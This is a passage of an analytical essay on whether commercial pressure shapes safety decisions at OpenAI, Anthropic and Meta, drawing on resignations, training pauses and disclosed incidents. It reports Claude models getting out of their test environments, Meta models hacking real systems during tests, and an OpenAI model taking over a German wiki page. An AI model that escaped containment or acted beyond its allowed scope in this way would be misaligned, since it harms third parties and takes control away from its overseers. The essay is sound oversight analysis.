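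A spokesperson replied that OpenAI makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The two training pauses and the cancelled launch support the second claim. The pauses don't refute Robinson, because both followed failures. The cancelled launch is the better counterexample, since tests stopped that model before it reached the public.

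Shortly before, OpenAI had dismissed three other safety researchers, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information. TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's resignation. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but dismissals like these could still make employees more hesitant to raise concerns about a launch, especially if they can't see the evidence.

### Anthropic's decisions

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic initially insisted its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. But Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had got out of their test environments in three of the more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs it reviewed, according to 北京商报, a Beijing business newspaper. An outside testing partner had set up the environments incorrectly. The two companies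 affected didn't notice until Anthropic told them.

A developer that runs tests on this scale will encounter failures as rare as three cases in 141,000, so it needs to decide in advance who can stop a test at a partner's site. Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, freezing the settings of some training environments and pausing non-essential training. Taking engineers off products is expensive, so this is reasonable evidence that safety staff, or executives who agreed with them, could win an argument about resources.

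Anthropic explains its decisions about internal use in its Risk Reports and in the system cards that accompany its models. These must also cover models it deployed internally between two reports. The record is useful because, unlike OpenAI in July, Anthropic has told outsiders in advance which two people are responsible for such decisions.

But a record published afterwards can't prevent a mistake. A model deployed internally the day after one report could do months of work before the next one. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for a separate analysis shortens this delay only for models it considers significantly riskier. The company also has a reason to conclude that its earlier decision was sound, since withdrawing the model would disrupt everyone who depends on it. A stricter record would state before deployment what the model may do and which result would lead the company to withdraw it.

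Anthropic's later pause on releasing new advanced models doesn't by itself settle any of this. The company's researchers might still use an unreleased model, and commercial pressure to make up for the delay could even lead them to use it more.

Former employees have criticised Anthropic too, though in more general terms than Robinson criticised OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote about constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew (2026)). Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Sharma didn't say which decisions, if any, prompted the resignation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left in September, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads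 Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. People who think the long-term danger is serious can therefore still disagree about whether Anthropic should have approved a particular model.

Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. As at OpenAI and Anthropic, the models caused harm before anyone had decided whether to launch them.

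### How good the evidence of commercial pressure is

Company documents are the most reliable evidence, and OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update comes closest to showing pressure on a decision. The company admitted that it had favoured users' enthusiasm over its testers' doubts. A business that sells subscriptions has good reason to care about users' enthusiasm, though it isn't the same as revenue. OpenAI's August statement about "great cost and delays" shows that safety measures were expensive and that the company paid for them. Neither document shows pressure as directly as the JPMorgan email that urged staff to keep up the pressure on the bank's model reviewers.

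Leike, Robinson, Sharma and Coxon all criticized companies they had worked for, and did so under their own names. Robinson's account is the most useful for judging launches because he worked on 12 of them. But all four left, and employees who were satisfied with the reviews had less reason to write about them. The critics' statements are also mostly about culture, so it is hard to tie the pressure they describe to any one approval.

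The anonymous reports are more specific. The employees who described the GPT-4o tests mentioned a length of time, a deadline and a party, and OpenAI's reply about a stressful launch is consistent with much of their account. Readers still can't tell how close those employees were to the decision. Reuters' sources described overloaded staff in 2026, but the overload may have come from commercial haste or from the amount of data the tests produced.

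Timing is the weakest evidence. OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness work while preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics have linked the two. But during the same months it slowed Astra, paused training twice and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The planned sale could have pushed it in either direction, because a company about to sell shares wants both to look efficient and to avoid a scandal.

All this is good evidence that OpenAI's staff often worked under commercial pressure, and some evidence that the pressure affected the GPT-4o launch. It is poor evidence that pressure caused the mistakes of 27 June and 7 July, because staff who misread an alert and leaders who hadn't heard about the earlier signs could have made the same decisions at a company with no competitors.

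### Decisions that stay private

The public record probably makes developers look more permissive than they are. Suppose a developer considers 100 requests to expand its models' authority in a year, refuses 20, and approves 80. If four of the approved expansions cause incidents that outsiders notice, the public hears about those four and none of the 20 refusals.

Delays tend to become public when customers are already waiting, as they were for OpenAI's downloadable model. But if a reviewer refuses a research team's request to let an agent run unattended for a week, nobody outside the company is likely to find out.

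Some omissions make developers look better. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI waited weeks to disclose a separate incident in which one of its models took over a page on a German wiki. The company is now working on rules for disclosing such incidents. A developer can also announce the pauses that make it look careful and not disclose the requests that an executive approved over a reviewer's objection.

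Developers could correct part of this without revealing anything about their models by publishing how many expansions staff requested, how many the reviewers refused and how often an executive overrode them. The number of overrides would be harder to dismiss than the number of refusals, which, as with change advisory boards, would miss the requests that staff withdrew because they expected a refusal.
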